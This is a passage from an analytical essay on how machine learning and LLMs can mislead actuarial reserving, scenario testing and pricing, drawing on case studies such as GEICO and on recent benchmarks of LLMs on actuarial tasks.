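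In that portfolio of car injury claims, settlement had slowed, so the reserve estimated from payments was too low. Adjusting for the slowdown raised it from $35.3 million to $42.5 million. A second estimate used incurred claims, which are payments plus case estimates (what claims staff expect open claims to cost). Staff had been setting these estimates more cautiously, and correcting for that lowered the second reserve from $43.5 million to $40.6 million. Together, the two adjustments reduced the gap between the methods by about three-quarters.

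Averaging unadjusted methods is not a safe alternative. In Berquist and Sherman's medical malpractice example, case estimates per open claim had grown by around 30% a year, while payments per closed claim had grown by only about 15%. They concluded that the range of reasonable reserves could lie entirely outside the range of the original estimates.

An actuary can also misdiagnose the problem before applying the adjustment. *Updating the Berquist Sherman Paper* (Sherman, 2010) describes a workers' compensation insurer after the waiting period for benefits fell from five days to two. The number of claims for lost wages rose by 50%. The insurer closed claims at a higher rate and the average claim fell, probably because many of the new claims were for short absences. The insurer attributed these changes to faster settlement and better safety measures. A consultant who did not know about the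 new waiting period applied the adjustment, which the falling average seemed to support, and badly underestimated the final cost.

The closed-claim ratio is therefore only as accurate as the counts behind it. Sherman reports that Thorne, in a 1978 discussion of *Loss Reserve Adequacy Testing*, also warned that the adjustment could magnify errors if the mix of large and small claims had changed. Switching to incurred claims doesn't always avoid the problem. Duvall (1992) reports in *Testing for Shifts in Reserve Adequacy* that faster closing distorts those too if claims settle for more than their case estimates.

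Sherman says the most useful part of the 1977 paper was its list of 32 questions for the heads of claims, underwriting and other departments. The list has since grown to 58. Sherman also tells actuaries to distrust quick, slick answers, because managers may want to make their own department look good.

Some changes are not in the data yet, so no formula can learn them from it. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) gives an example in which the actuary expects settlement to take four months longer, perhaps because of a court backlog. The method can train its payment pattern on past claims and test it on later ones, but neither set contains the coming delay, so the actuary has to enter it by hand. The method then shifts payments to later periods until the average settlement time is four months longer, without changing their total.

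### People misdiagnose problems too

Actuaries and managers made these mistakes long before they had machine learning. The American motor insurer GEICO nearly collapsed in 1976, and Sherman traces this to a decision around 1971. A new president, a former head of claims, told staff to set each case estimate at the lowest amount the claim could reasonably settle for, instead of the most likely amount. This made incurred claims look lower than they were, and GEICO didn't raise its prices for six years, despite high inflation. When outside consultants checked payments and claim counts in addition to incurred claims, they found a reserve shortfall of $500 million, equal to the company's surplus.

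Confirmation bias can make such mistakes hard to undo, because people look for evidence that supports their first explanation. The Actuarial Review (2026) covered a session on recognising and countering this bias in loss reserving.

Algorithms can also be less sensitive to this kind of distortion than one might expect. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) tested a neural network for reserving on case estimates that were distorted downward, most strongly early in a claim's life. This resembles what happened at GEICO. The distortion affected the network's predictions, but for recent claims the network still did better than one without case estimates. The total reserve suffered more than the predictions for individual claims, which is a drawback because an insurer has to hold enough money for all its claims together.

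There is some evidence that training can cope with a slowdown once it appears in the data. In the example from *Supervising the Chain Ladder*, the pattern trained on payments gave a reserve 1.1% below the amount that emerged, while both standard chain-ladder patterns gave reserves that were too high. But the same method trained on incurred claims gave a reserve 31.4% too low, and the dataset was chosen to demonstrate the method.

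This objection is right that people are not reliably better at diagnosis, and it weakens the case for using a person for every check, since software can calculate closed-claim ratios every month and flag a jump from 50% to 60% at almost no cost. But a model given only payments cannot distinguish the last three columns of the settlement table. Adding the counts would let it do so, but it could still make the consultant's mistake about the waiting period. Knowing about the rule change would have helped in that case. An actuary can get such information by asking, and an LLM might find it if the insurer gave it access to internal documents.

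### Can language models frame the problem?

Published tests of LLMs on actuarial work mostly do not measure whether a model starts from the wrong problem. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 12,050 questions from the exams of 16 actuarial associations. The best overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 93.3% on actuarial knowledge but only 56.3% on case analysis, which requires combining evidence from long business documents. Five people with actuarial training scored 84.4% on knowledge and 79.6% on case analysis.

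The human figures come from a sample of 300 questions, so the comparison is rough. The case questions also had several correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose exactly the right set. Newer models have been released since, and the gap may have narrowed. A more lasting limitation is that the questions are already framed for the model. If one option is that settlement has become faster, the model does not have to produce that possibility itself.

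In the spreadsheet and programming tasks, the models could usually produce something that ran. Chen and colleagues found that few of the errors came from failing to use the tools at all. More often, a model misused a function or got the actuarial method or calculation wrong. A user who checked only that the code ran would miss many of these mistakes.

Other benchmarks have a similar focus. *ActuBench* (2026) uses several LLM agents to generate and evaluate actuarial reasoning tasks based on a syllabus. The Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, has invited proposals for a benchmark limited to problems with objectively measurable, reproducible answers. This restriction makes scoring easier, but it favours tasks in which someone has already defined the problem.

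The settlement example could be used in the test with mis-specified tasks suggested in the previous section. A researcher could give an LLM the payment history, ask how much prices should rise, and record whether it asks for claim counts before answering. In some versions, the counts would show faster settlement, and in others a real deterioration. Using both would catch an LLM that always blames settlement speed as well as one that always recommends a price rise. Actuaries could take the same test under the same time limit to see whether they are any better at noticing that the question is wrong.

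## Choosing the wrong scenarios

Even when an actuary has framed the problem correctly, the answer depends on which scenarios the calculation covers. A reserve that is ample while interest rates stay between 2% and 4% may be far too small if they jump to 6%. Trained algorithms can help generate scenarios, cut thousands of them down to a few, and quickly estimate what each would cost, but each of these uses can leave out the scenarios that matter most.

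### How actuaries use scenarios

The simplest use of scenarios is a stress test, in which the actuary calculates the result under a single named scenario. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common rules, prescribes 16 scenarios for life insurers. In one, "pop up, low equity", interest rates jump and stay high while shares do badly. If the worst of the 16 raises the reserve by less than 6% of the value of the policies' benefits, the insurer may skip a much larger calculation.

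The choice of scenarios affects whether a group of policies passes. NAIC's *Generator of Economic Scenarios (GOES) (E/A) Subgroup Exposure* (2024) describes a trial in which 20 of 23 groups passed with the old scenarios and 17 of 22 passed with proposed new ones. When the new scenarios started from higher interest rates, 11 of 19 passed.

The larger calculation uses thousands of possible future paths of interest rates, share prices and inflation, simulated by a program called an economic scenario generator. *Signature-based validation of real-world economic scenarios* (2022) explains that paths used for risk calculations should be realistic given past data or expert expectations. A model of the insurer's assets and policies then calculates the result along each path. For variable annuities, which are savings policies whose value follows investment funds, the US reserve depends on the average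 result over the worst 30% of paths. Actuaries call this average CTE70, short for conditional tail expectation.

Insurers also use scenarios to set capital. Under Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to withstand a 1-in-200-year loss, meaning a loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in the coming year.

### When history lacks the event

Suppose every year has a 0.5% chance of such a loss, independent of other years. The probability that thirty years of data contain no example is 0.995^30, or about 86%. Even 200 years would contain none 37% of the time, and an insurer would need 598 years of data for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the thirty years do contain an example, a simple count gives a frequency of at least 1 in 30, which is over six times the true rate.

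Running more simulations does not solve this. About 50 of 10,000 simulated years will be worse than the 1-in-200 level, but how bad they are depends on the same thirty years of data and on the formula the modeller chose to extrapolate from that data.

Thirty years of data can be badly misleading, as the inflation of 2021–2023 showed. From 1991 to 2020, annual US consumer price inflation never reached 6%. It hit 9.1% in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its target interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by July 2023. Such a change quickly makes an insurer's old assumptions expensive. If an actuary reserves £40 million for claims due in two years, assuming that costs will rise by 2% a year, but they rise by 8% a year, the claims will cost about £44.8 million.

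A longer history would have helped, since US inflation had exceeded 14% in 1980. But older data may be less relevant, so someone has to decide how much weight to give them. NAIC's *Amendment Proposal Form*, a draft from April 2025, sets out two ways of doing this. Under the old rule, simulated long-term interest rates tended towards a target calculated from the 20-year US government bond rate:

target = 20% × 50-year median + 30% × 10-year average + 50% × 3-year average

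With invented figures of 5%, 2.5% and 2%, the target is 2.75%. If the market rate then jumps to 5% and stays there for a year, the target rises only to 3.25% after rounding. The simulated paths would therefore tend to fall back from 5%. That might be right, but assuming it would be costly if the change lasted.

US insurers began moving to a new scenario generator in 2026, according to *Everything GOES*, a podcast by its supplier, Conning. The generator's draft interest rate benchmarks use data from May 1953 to December 2021, with a weight that halves for every 15 years of age. A month in 1981 therefore counts about 16% as much as a month in 2021, and the last 15 years carry roughly half the total weight. The data stop three months before the Federal Reserve began raising rates. Regulators also considered criteria other than the historical data before fixing the benchmarks.

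### The essay in praise of judgement

*In Praise of Actuarial Judgment: The Dangers of Relying on Historical Data* (Gutterman, 2024) argues that decisions like these need an experienced actuary. The essay won second prize in a competition on potentially catastrophic risks from AI. The Society of Actuaries' *Risks Emerging from Artificial Intelligence Widespread Use* (2024) collects the entries.

Gutterman's argument has four steps:

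1. Actuaries and AI models both look for patterns in past data.
2. Those patterns mislead when conditions change, so choosing and adjusting the relevant history can matter as much as projecting it.
3. An AI model cannot by itself ask all the right questions, be sceptical, or judge whether data are relevant to the purpose.
4. An experienced actuary should therefore supervise each step, or "over-reliance on an AI model can lead to failure and added risk".

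The inflation figures support the second step. Gutterman's main evidence for the third is a series of exchanges with ChatGPT. When asked how to treat outliers, which may be faulty data or an early warning, ChatGPT listed sensible methods but left the choice to the analyst. Its list of coming mortality risks included heart disease, pandemics, antibiotic resistance, extreme weather, climate tipping points, war and misinformation.

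That second list does not fit the thesis well. Climate tipping points barely appear in past death records, but people have written about them, so an LLM trained on text can mention them. In this respect it is less tied to the past than a model fitted to a mortality table. But the list included no probabilities or numbers of deaths, so an actuary could not use it to set capital. When Gutterman asked which risks mattered most in high-income countries, the answer no longer included war. The exchanges also date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

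The fourth step assumes that actuaries supply what the algorithm lacks. But Gutterman's clearest example of relying too much on the past is a personal one, in which an actuary working without AI followed old patterns when later changes in conditions would have led to quite different conclusions. The essay makes a good case for checking whether the past is relevant, but it doesn't measure how often an actuary's judgement improves a forecast. An insurer could measure this by comparing the algorithm's reserves for the end of 2020, and the actuary's adjusted figures, with what the claims eventually cost.

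Gutterman expects AI to produce alternative scenarios faster than older software, and does not reject it for this work. The next two techniques are also used for speed, but they can lose extreme events even when the original scenarios include them.

### Cutting thousands of scenarios to a few

Running every policy through every scenario can take days. Around the mid-1990s, actuaries began looking for smaller sets of scenarios that represent a larger one, according to the Society of Actuaries (2016). Conning's *Everything GOES Episode 1 transcript* addresses insurers that run only 200 or 1,000 of the 10,000 available scenarios. With 200 equally weighted scenarios, an average over the worst 30% uses 60 of them, but an average over the worst 2%, which US capital rules have used for variable annuities, uses only four.

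Many reduction methods compare the paths' inputs. One measures the distance between paths A and B as

d(A, B) = √Σ(v_A,t − v_B,t)²

where v_t is today's value of £1 paid in year t, given the path's interest rates. Chueh, Johnson and Qi (2013), in *Stochastic Model Efficiency Applications*, describe how to choose representative paths, or pivots, with such a formula:

1. Take any path as the first pivot.
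2. Make the path farthest from it the second pivot.
3. Assign each remaining path to its nearest pivot, and make the path farthest from the existing pivots the next one.
4. Repeat until there are enough pivots, then give each a probability.

In practice, a pivot's probability is usually the share of paths in its group. Clustering is similar, but keeps the path at the centre of each group. The significance method is simpler. It gives each path a single score based on its interest rates, sorts the paths by score and takes, say, every fiftieth. The tool in the NAIC's trial sorted paths by either an interest rate score or the growth of a share fund.

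None of these comparisons includes what the policies cost the insurer. Suppose an insurer guarantees that a customer's fund will be worth at least £100. Interest rates stay at 3% in paths A and B, and at 5% in C and D. The fund ends at £130 in A, £60 in B, £120 in C and £110 in D. The insurer has to pay only in B, where the shortfall is £40, so the average cost is £10. A method that groups paths by interest rate and keeps one from each group could keep either A or B. If it keeps A, the average cost falls to zero, and if it keeps B, the average doubles to £20.

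The most useful published figures come from *Model Efficiency Study Results* (Rosner, 2011), for which twelve life insurers tested such methods on their own models. Representative scenarios estimated average costs fairly well, with errors of 0.9% to 5.3% in six blocks of business after 58% to 93% of the paths were cut. The results for bad outcomes were more mixed, as the table shows.

| Method and block of business | Error in average of worst 30% | Error further into the tail |
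|---|---|---|
| Clustering, first block | 1.1% | 8.0% (worst 10%) |
| Clustering, second block | 10.7% | 41.7% (worst 10%) |
| Other distance methods, third block | 11.8% | 10.3% (worst 5%) |

Clustering became much less accurate further into the tail, but the other methods did not. Three blocks are too few to show which result is typical, and Rosner offers the figures only as general guidance.

The errors do not necessarily make reserves too low. In results from one company, the reduced sets showed no visible bias, but each part of the distribution was less stable because fewer paths represented it. Two standard statistical tests could not distinguish the reduced distributions from the full one, so passing them does not show that the right scenarios were kept. An actuary who relied on those tests could miss a large error in the tail.

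Another method in Rosner's study ranks scenarios by cost. The actuary runs a random 5% of policies through all 1,000 scenarios, picks the 400 worst, runs every policy through those, and averages the worst 300. In Rosner's example, this cuts the computing time from 5.8 days to 2.6. In tests on four blocks, it found 65% to 100% of the scenarios that belonged in the worst 300 or their equivalent, and the average error ranged from zero to −3.8%. These errors can only lower the reserve, because replacing one of the worst scenarios with a milder one always reduces the average.

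*KKT Atlas* (2026) draws the same distinction between methods designed to stay close to the original distribution and methods that account for the effect on the result. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (2015) describes one of the second kind, which merges all the scenarios that cannot affect the tail and keeps the rest separate. It preserves the worst outcomes but generally distorts the average, so an insurer that needs both figures may need two sets of scenarios. Actuarial software has also moved toward the second kind. In Nezlin's *AXIS System Optimization Tools*, machine learning chooses scenarios that preserve the distribution of quantities such as the present value of cash flows.

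US rules in force in 2024 warned that many techniques for reducing the number of scenarios are suited to estimating averages and could make tail estimates less accurate. The rules also required some life insurers that used fewer scenarios to choose them with the prescribed tool. The April 2025 draft removes this requirement, so insurers must instead show that their method meets the general test for simplifications. Actuaries can then choose a method that suits their policies, but they are also responsible for finding out what it discards.

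### Fast substitutes for a slow model

Capital calculations also require the insurer to know what its policies would be worth in each possible state of the world a year from now. *Approximation of stochastic insurer balance-sheet results using signatures of economic scenarios* (2026) explains that valuing them in a single state takes its own set of simulations. With 10,000 states and 1,000 paths from each, the insurer has to run its model 10 million times. At one second a run, that takes about 116 days.

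Krah, Nikolić and Korn (2019), in *Machine Learning in Least-Squares Monte Carlo Proxy Modeling of Life Insurance Companies*, describe a common shortcut. The insurer trains a fast substitute, usually called a proxy model, on a limited number of runs of the full one:

1. Choose the risks that drive the result, such as interest rates, share prices and cancellations.
2. Generate many possible states of the world in a year's time.
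3. Run the full model along only a few paths from each state, which gives a rough estimate of the loss.
4. Fit a function that predicts the loss from the risks. The errors in the rough estimates largely cancel out in the fit.
5. Test the function on states that it was not trained on.
6. Use it to calculate the loss in a very large number of states, and read off the level exceeded in 0.5% of them.

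With 10,000 states and two paths from each, the training runs would take under six hours. Krah and colleagues tried several kinds of function, from ordinary regression and GLMs to more flexible methods. *A neural network model for solvency calculations in life insurance* (2020) uses a neural network for the same purpose. With such substitutes, the insurer still needs the full model but has to run it fewer times.

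A substitute can fail badly if customers or managers behave differently in a crisis. Suppose an insurer has £1 billion of savings policies that customers can cash in at face value, backed by bonds that lose 7% of their price for each percentage point rise in interest rates. Normally, 5% of customers leave in a year. Once rates have risen by more than two points, another 10% of customers leave for each further point, because they can earn more elsewhere. The insurer has to sell bonds at a loss to pay them.

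| Rise in interest rates | Customers leaving | Fall in bond price | True loss | Substitute's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 7% | £3.5m | £3.5m |
| 2 points | 5% | 14% | £7m | £7m |
| 4 points | 25% | 28% | £70m | £14m |

A straight line fitted to rises of up to two points matches the training data perfectly, but at four points it gives only a fifth of the true loss. Rates rose by more than four points in 2022 and 2023. The actuary could not tell from the £14 million estimate that anything was wrong. *Is life really difficult*, a consultancy paper on these methods, says that a good fit is also meaningless when the training scenarios leave out a risk. Its example is changes in the shape of the yield curve (how interest rates vary with the length of a loan), which insurers often omit.

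A capital figure depends on the substitute's accuracy near the 1-in-200 level, so testing the substitute on new states helps only if some of them are extreme. Out of 1,000 states drawn at random from the coming year's possibilities, only about five will be beyond that level, and even large errors in those five may barely change the average error.

The actuary can measure the substitute's error fairly quickly by running the full model on the 50 states that the substitute ranks around the 1-in-200 loss. This takes about 14 hours at 1,000 paths each. But it would miss a state that the substitute wrongly ranks as harmless, such as the four-point rise, so the actuary should also test states with extreme inputs, whatever their estimated cost. The check can still find only differences between the two models. If the full model also assumes that 5% of customers always leave, both will give £14 million.

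### Experts choose familiar scenarios too

An actuary might think to test what customers would do if rates rose by four points, but people also tend to test what they already know. The 16 prescribed US scenarios usefully include a rise in rates together with poor share returns, which is what happened in 2022. But they all concern interest rates and investment returns, and none combines, for example, a market fall with a pandemic. In the NAIC's trial, one group of term life policies passed the 16-scenario test, yet the full simulation produced a higher reserve than either of the two simpler calculations. The insurer had only just built its simulation model, so early errors in the model may partly explain this result.

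Deo (2026) argues in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* that people who pick scenarios by hand can overlook dangerous combinations or give too much attention to implausible ones. Deo's method starts from the mathematical result that large losses usually come about in one of the most likely ways.

Suppose an insurer faces two independent, normally distributed risks, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and fails when they add up to 4. An expert who tests one risk at a time might set the first to 4 and leave the second at zero. The relative likelihood of a pair (x, y) is exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which is e⁻⁸ for that scenario and e⁻⁴ when both risks are at 2. The second scenario is thus about 55 times as likely, although neither of its two moderately bad events would look alarming alone.

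Deo uses this principle to extend observed data into more extreme scenarios while keeping the relative plausibility of different causes. In experiments on two models of financial networks, the method reproduced the pattern of large losses, even where the comparison generators produced no extreme cases. This is good evidence that an algorithm can find damaging scenarios that are missing from the historical record. But the search needs a model of how the risks cause losses. If that model leaves out customers who cash in their policies, the search will not find the £70 million loss.

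LLMs could in principle suggest such a missing cause, since they can draw on accounts of past crises. An updated version of *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025), with runs from August 2026, tested two small LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each LLM wrote recession scenarios for the G7 economies from 30 storylines, and a separate model converted the scenarios into losses on investment portfolios. The storylines came with a suggested range for how far economic growth would fall short of the forecast.

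GPT-5.6-luna's average shortfall at each level of severity was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the range, even though it was told not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the model's recessions became 1.6 points milder, the wrong direction for a test of whether an insurer has enough capital. The ten most damaging scenarios for the main portfolio all came from one storyline, a currency and funding crisis in emerging markets. An automatic plausibility check rejected only 2 of GPT-5.6-luna's 840 scenarios. Llama's scenarios varied far more, but in 90% of cases they contradicted the changes it had stated.

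Individual scenarios were also hard to reproduce. When Soleimani repeated the GPT-5.6-luna run with the same settings, only 54% of the growth figures were identical, although the average losses hardly changed. An actuary who bases a decision on one generated scenario should save it, because a second run may not reproduce it. Soleimani recommends that LLMs write the story and identify the affected industries, and that a person or an established rule set the severity.

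This advice fits the results, but larger models might set severity better. The experiment did not test whether an LLM can identify a danger that experts have missed, because a person wrote all 30 storylines.

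## Acting on recommendations nobody has checked

Even when an actuary frames the problem correctly, tests the right scenarios and gets a sound prediction, the insurer can still make a mistake in turning that prediction into an action, such as charging a price or investigating a claim. If nobody checks the recommendation, the insurer may repeat the mistake on thousands of policies before anyone notices.

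### From prediction to recommendation

A decision rule converts a prediction into a recommended action. A simple rule for pricing is:

price = expected claims ÷ (1 − share of the price needed for expenses and profit)

The young city driver in the first section has expected claims of £432 a year. If expenses and profit take 25% of the price, the driver should pay £432 ÷ 0.75 = £576. Suppose a programmer adds 25% to the expected claims instead, which gives £540. Expenses and profit take £135 of that, leaving £405 to pay claims of £432. The insurer is £27 short on this policy, or £2.7 million short on 100,000 like it. A validator who compared predicted claims with actual claims would miss this mistake, because it comes after the prediction.

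Other rules compare a prediction with a threshold. Suppose a model correctly estimates that each claim in a group has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Investigating a claim is worthwhile if

p·B > C + (1 − p)·H

where p is the chance of fraud, B is the amount saved by catching it, C is the cost of investigating, and H is the harm done by delaying an honest customer's payment. This resembles the earlier rule for when a review pays. If B is £4,000, C is £250 and the insurer ignores H, it should investigate any claim with a chance of fraud above 6.25%. Each investigation in this group then gains £150 on average. A rule that investigates only when fraud is more likely than not would skip the whole group, at a cost of £1.5 million over 10,000 claims.

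But if each delay to an honest customer does £200 of harm, the threshold rises to 10.7%, and the insurer should leave these claims alone. The 10% estimate is correct in both cases. The recommendation depends on H, which someone has to estimate, and checking the fraud model's accuracy does not test that estimate.

In reserving, the choice of estimate can be hidden in how the model is trained. Actuarial Post's *Reserving machine learning and the myth of the silver bullet* describes a range of reasonable best estimates from which the insurer has to select one. Suppose a block of claims has an 80% chance of costing £10 million and a 20% chance of costing £60 million. Training a model to minimise its average squared error pushes its estimate towards the mean, £20 million. Training it to minimise its average absolute error pushes the estimate towards the median, £10 million. Both models work as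 designed, but an insurer that reserves the median will be £10 million short on average.

Converting one model's output into another's input also involves choices. Soleimani, whose experiment with recession scenarios the previous section described, had to assume how far share prices fall for each percentage point of lost economic growth. The results were expressed as multiples of a benchmark for a bad quarter's loss. The average multiple was 3.48 with an assumed fall of 2% and 4.61 with 5%, although the scenarios from GPT-5.6-luna were the same. The multiple also depended on the benchmark. For one portfolio, it was 3.94 with a benchmark from resampled past returns, but 2.43 with one from a statistical model of changing volatility. Soleimani reports all these figures, but an insurer's board might see only one.

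### How one mistake spreads

In *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence for Actuaries*, a report for the Society of Actuaries, the technology analyst Raden (2019) gave a brief early warning about relying on repeatable algorithms without human oversight. Raden argues that nobody evaluates most algorithms once they are in use, because people wrongly assume that algorithms don't make mistakes. Algorithms also run much more often than people make decisions, so they repeat a bias many more times. Users may accept the output because they don't usually understand probabilities or confidence intervals, and some have no option to reject it.

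Raden gives no data for these claims. The claim about evaluation is probably too sweeping for core actuarial models, since comparing expected with actual results is a normal part of the control cycle. It is more plausible for tools whose output is hard to compare with an outcome, such as a program that summarises medical records for underwriters.

The claim about scale follows from arithmetic. Suppose the pricing errors on individual policies have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average error over n policies then has a standard deviation of

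σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table uses σ = £50 and n = 10,000.

| Correlation between errors | Typical average error per policy | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent mistakes) | £0.50 | £5,000 |
| 0.1 | £15.82 | £158,000 |
| 1 (the same mistake every time) | £50 | £500,000 |

Shared mistakes add up instead of mostly cancelling out as independent ones do. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors makes the total error about 32 times as large as it would be if they were independent.

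People can share a mistake too. GEICO's instruction to set low case estimates was a decision rule that claims staff applied by hand. A shared mistake is, however, easier to see in the totals and can be corrected for everyone at once. The £27 shortfall on each motor policy would probably show up in the insurer's profits within a year or two. But totals are less useful when a mistake affects only one group, as when the care-management algorithm understated Black patients' needs.

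A bad assumption in one actuarial model can also feed into another, as two practitioners, Liu and Young, warn in *The Actuary* (2026). Suppose a pricing model predicts that claims will be 70% of premiums, but they will turn out to be 80%. At the end of the first year, customers have reported few of the claims, so the reserving actuary starts from the pricing model's 70%. On £100 million of premiums, the reserve is £10 million too low. The price then looks adequate in the accounts because the reserve is based on the same assumption.

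In the March 2026 bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Marc Schmitt of the University of Oxford extends the argument to interactions between organisations. Schmitt argues that several firms' models can amplify a small disturbance when they learn from similar data and react to one another's outputs, even if each works well alone. For example, if one motor insurer underprices young drivers and its rivals' algorithms follow the market price, they will copy the mistake. Schmitt developed the argument for financial markets, and the article gives no figures for insurance.

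### What the recommendation leaves out

A report that copies a model's recommendations can leave out their uncertainty. Suppose a model estimates that motor and home premiums should both rise by 5%, with a likely range of 4% to 6% for motor and −10% to 20% for home. A table of recommended changes might show only the 5% for each. A manager could reasonably act on the motor figure at once, but the range for home insurance is so wide that the right change might be a cut.

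Reporting a shortfall without the forecast behind it can be just as misleading. In Soleimani's main run, the recessions looked worst for the United States, where growth fell an average of 4.10 percentage points short of the forecast, and mildest for Italy, at 3.51 points. But Italy's economy shrank more, by 3.01% compared with 2.00% for the United States. Italy's shortfall was smaller because its forecast was lower. A reader who saw only the shortfalls might conclude that the LLM had detected a particular weakness in the American economy. Soleimani found that it had mostly generated similar recessions for every country, and that subtracting different forecasts created most of the ranking.

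Missing information can be harder to notice in fluent text than in a table, where it leaves an empty cell. In the Research Institute's bulletin, Jeff Heaton of the reinsurer RGA describes asking an LLM twice for a one-sentence summary of the life insurance concerns in a synthetic medical record. Both answers described a 50-year-old man with uncontrolled high blood pressure and early type 2 diabetes. Only the first mentioned that he did not smoke and had no history of cardiovascular events, and only the second mentioned abnormal blood fats, a sedentary lifestyle and a family history of related disease. An underwriter who received just one of these summaries would have had no sign that anything was missing.

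Heaton then asked an LLM to rate the similarity of the two answers, which it put at 7 out of 10. A more precise prompt, which asked for a ranked list of documented concerns with medical categories and severity scores, consistently produced answers rated 9 or 10. These similarity ratings are only a rough guide, because Heaton tested one record and used an LLM as the judge. Heaton expects the severity scores to vary most and doubts that insurers would trust an LLM to set them. The severity scores are also the part of the answer closest to a recommendation, since an insurer could use them to set a premium or decline an application.

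An alarming explanation is also weak evidence that a scenario predicts a large fall in growth. Soleimani used another language model to score how severe each scenario's explanation sounded, and compared the scores with the predicted fall. A perfect match would have given a correlation of −1. For GPT-5.6-luna, it was about −0.12 in the first run and −0.11 in the second. The match was closer among the mildest scenarios, and Soleimani had not tested the severity scores against human readers. Even so, an actuary should not assume that the scenario with the most alarming explanation is the most severe test of an insurer's finances.

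Exam questions give some idea of how often plausible actuarial text may contain a flaw. In the April 2026 run behind *ActuBench*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted actuarial questions with answers and explanations, and OpenAI's o3 checked them for ambiguity, factual errors and missing assumptions. o3 flagged more than three in five drafts, and about 15% of the questions were still flagged after one attempt at repair. These flags are one model's assessments of another's work, so they do not establish the true error rate. But if even a third of the initial flags were right, about one in five first drafts had a flaw that a user who accepted them unchecked would have missed.

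### A reserving trial

The headline figure from a British consultancy's test of neural networks on reserving is easy to misread. In an undated blog post, *The reserving actuary natural vs artificial intelligence*, Barnett Waddingham says it trained a network on hundreds of claims triangles, tables that show how each year's claims grew over time. The data went back to 2012, and to 1996 for the Lloyd's insurance market. Training took a few hours and included tens of versions of the network. The post gives the network's accuracy as around 40%, against at least 50% for graduates in their first actuarial job, and concludes that human actuaries still have the advantage.

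The two percentages measure different things. The network's 40% is a correlation between predicted and actual results. The graduates' 50% is only the firm's hope that their work will bear some resemblance to the final answer at least half the time. The graduates also start from the previous year's model and assumptions, whereas the network started from scratch. The trial therefore does not show that graduates are better at reserving than the network.

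Correlation is also a poor measure of whether a reserve is safe to use. Suppose three blocks of claims cost £10 million, £20 million and £60 million, and a model predicts £5 million, £10 million and £30 million. The correlation is perfect, but an insurer that followed the model would hold only half the money it needed.

Barnett Waddingham found that the network usually did better than simple GLMs, but that the chain-ladder method tended to do better still. The post gives no figures for this comparison, but the result is still a reason to test a complicated model against a simple one before using its reserve estimates. It may depend on the claims, since Rajandran's team reported the opposite for a GBM.

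Newer research has mostly moved from triangles to individual claims. Richman and Wüthrich (2026), in *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving*, still call the chain-ladder the most widely used reserving method in non-life insurance. They rearrange it so that one factor takes the latest payments straight to the final cost, instead of multiplying a series of yearly growth factors. This makes it easier to replace that factor with a neural network that uses the details of each claim. They present their small test on real data as a proof of concept. According to *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data*, models of individual claims tend to help most where the assumptions behind the chain-ladder or a GLM fail. If so, an insurer with a stable payment pattern may gain little from the added complexity, which also makes the reserve harder to check.

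### Checking code against known answers

LLMs can do actuarial programming reliably when someone has already worked out the right answers. In the 2026 version of their paper, Hatzesberger and Nonneman used a system of LLM agents to translate two reserving programs from R into Python. The main agents ran on a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The simpler program used the chain-ladder method, and the harder one fitted a generalized linear model (GLM) and simulated a range of possible reserves. The system translated each program ten times, and all twenty translations passed every test. The code varied between runs, but all ten chain-ladder translations produced the same reserve.

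The tests contributed a lot to this agreement. The researchers prepared them in advance from the original programs' results, so a translation that gave the wrong reserve would have failed. They also hid the expected values from the translating agent. If a translation failed, the system sent the error back for another attempt, and one run of the harder program needed four retries. An actuary who asks for a new reserve or price has no original program to check the result against. Hatzesberger and Nonneman also warn that code can pass its tests and still contain mistakes in parts the tests do not cover.

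An LLM did less well on a new calculation. In the Research Institute's bulletin, Igor Nikitin and Jose Sanchez describe adding to a pension model a benefit for the surviving spouse of a member who dies before retirement. Sanchez first wrote the code the usual way, using an AI tool only to complete lines, which took six hours. The next day, Sanchez tried to have AI write as much of the code as possible, which took eight. The AI handled the routine changes mostly correctly but repeatedly got the actuarial logic slightly wrong. Nikitin and Sanchez argue that almost-correct work is often more dangerous than obvious nonsense because it can survive a first review.

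The experiment covered one task done by one person, who already knew the requirements on the second day. That should have helped the AI-led attempt, so its slower time is somewhat stronger evidence than it seems. The bulletin came out in March 2026, and newer coding tools may do better. Even here, the code eventually passed its tests after a few manual edits, and the tests kept the earlier versions out of use.

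Chen and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark provides a larger sample. GPT-5.5 scored 69.2% on spreadsheet and R tasks, and people with actuarial training scored 84.9%. A number had to be within 0.2% of the reference answer to count as correct. The people were the same small group as in the earlier comparison. They got about 15% wrong, so an insurer also takes a risk when it accepts a colleague's spreadsheet without checking it.

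The average hides large differences between sources. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on tasks from the main American and British actuarial bodies but 61.4% on tasks from associations elsewhere, including Japan, Brazil and South Africa. Local rules may explain part of the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways. An insurer in São Paulo that relied on the higher score could check the model's work too little.

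### Asking the same question again

Running an LLM twice is an easy check, but it finds only mistakes that vary between runs. Mitch Stephenson, who works on model governance at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, reports in the Research Institute's bulletin that the same research prompt produced different lists of sources and descriptions of key themes at different times. Anyone who compared two of these answers would have known to look further.

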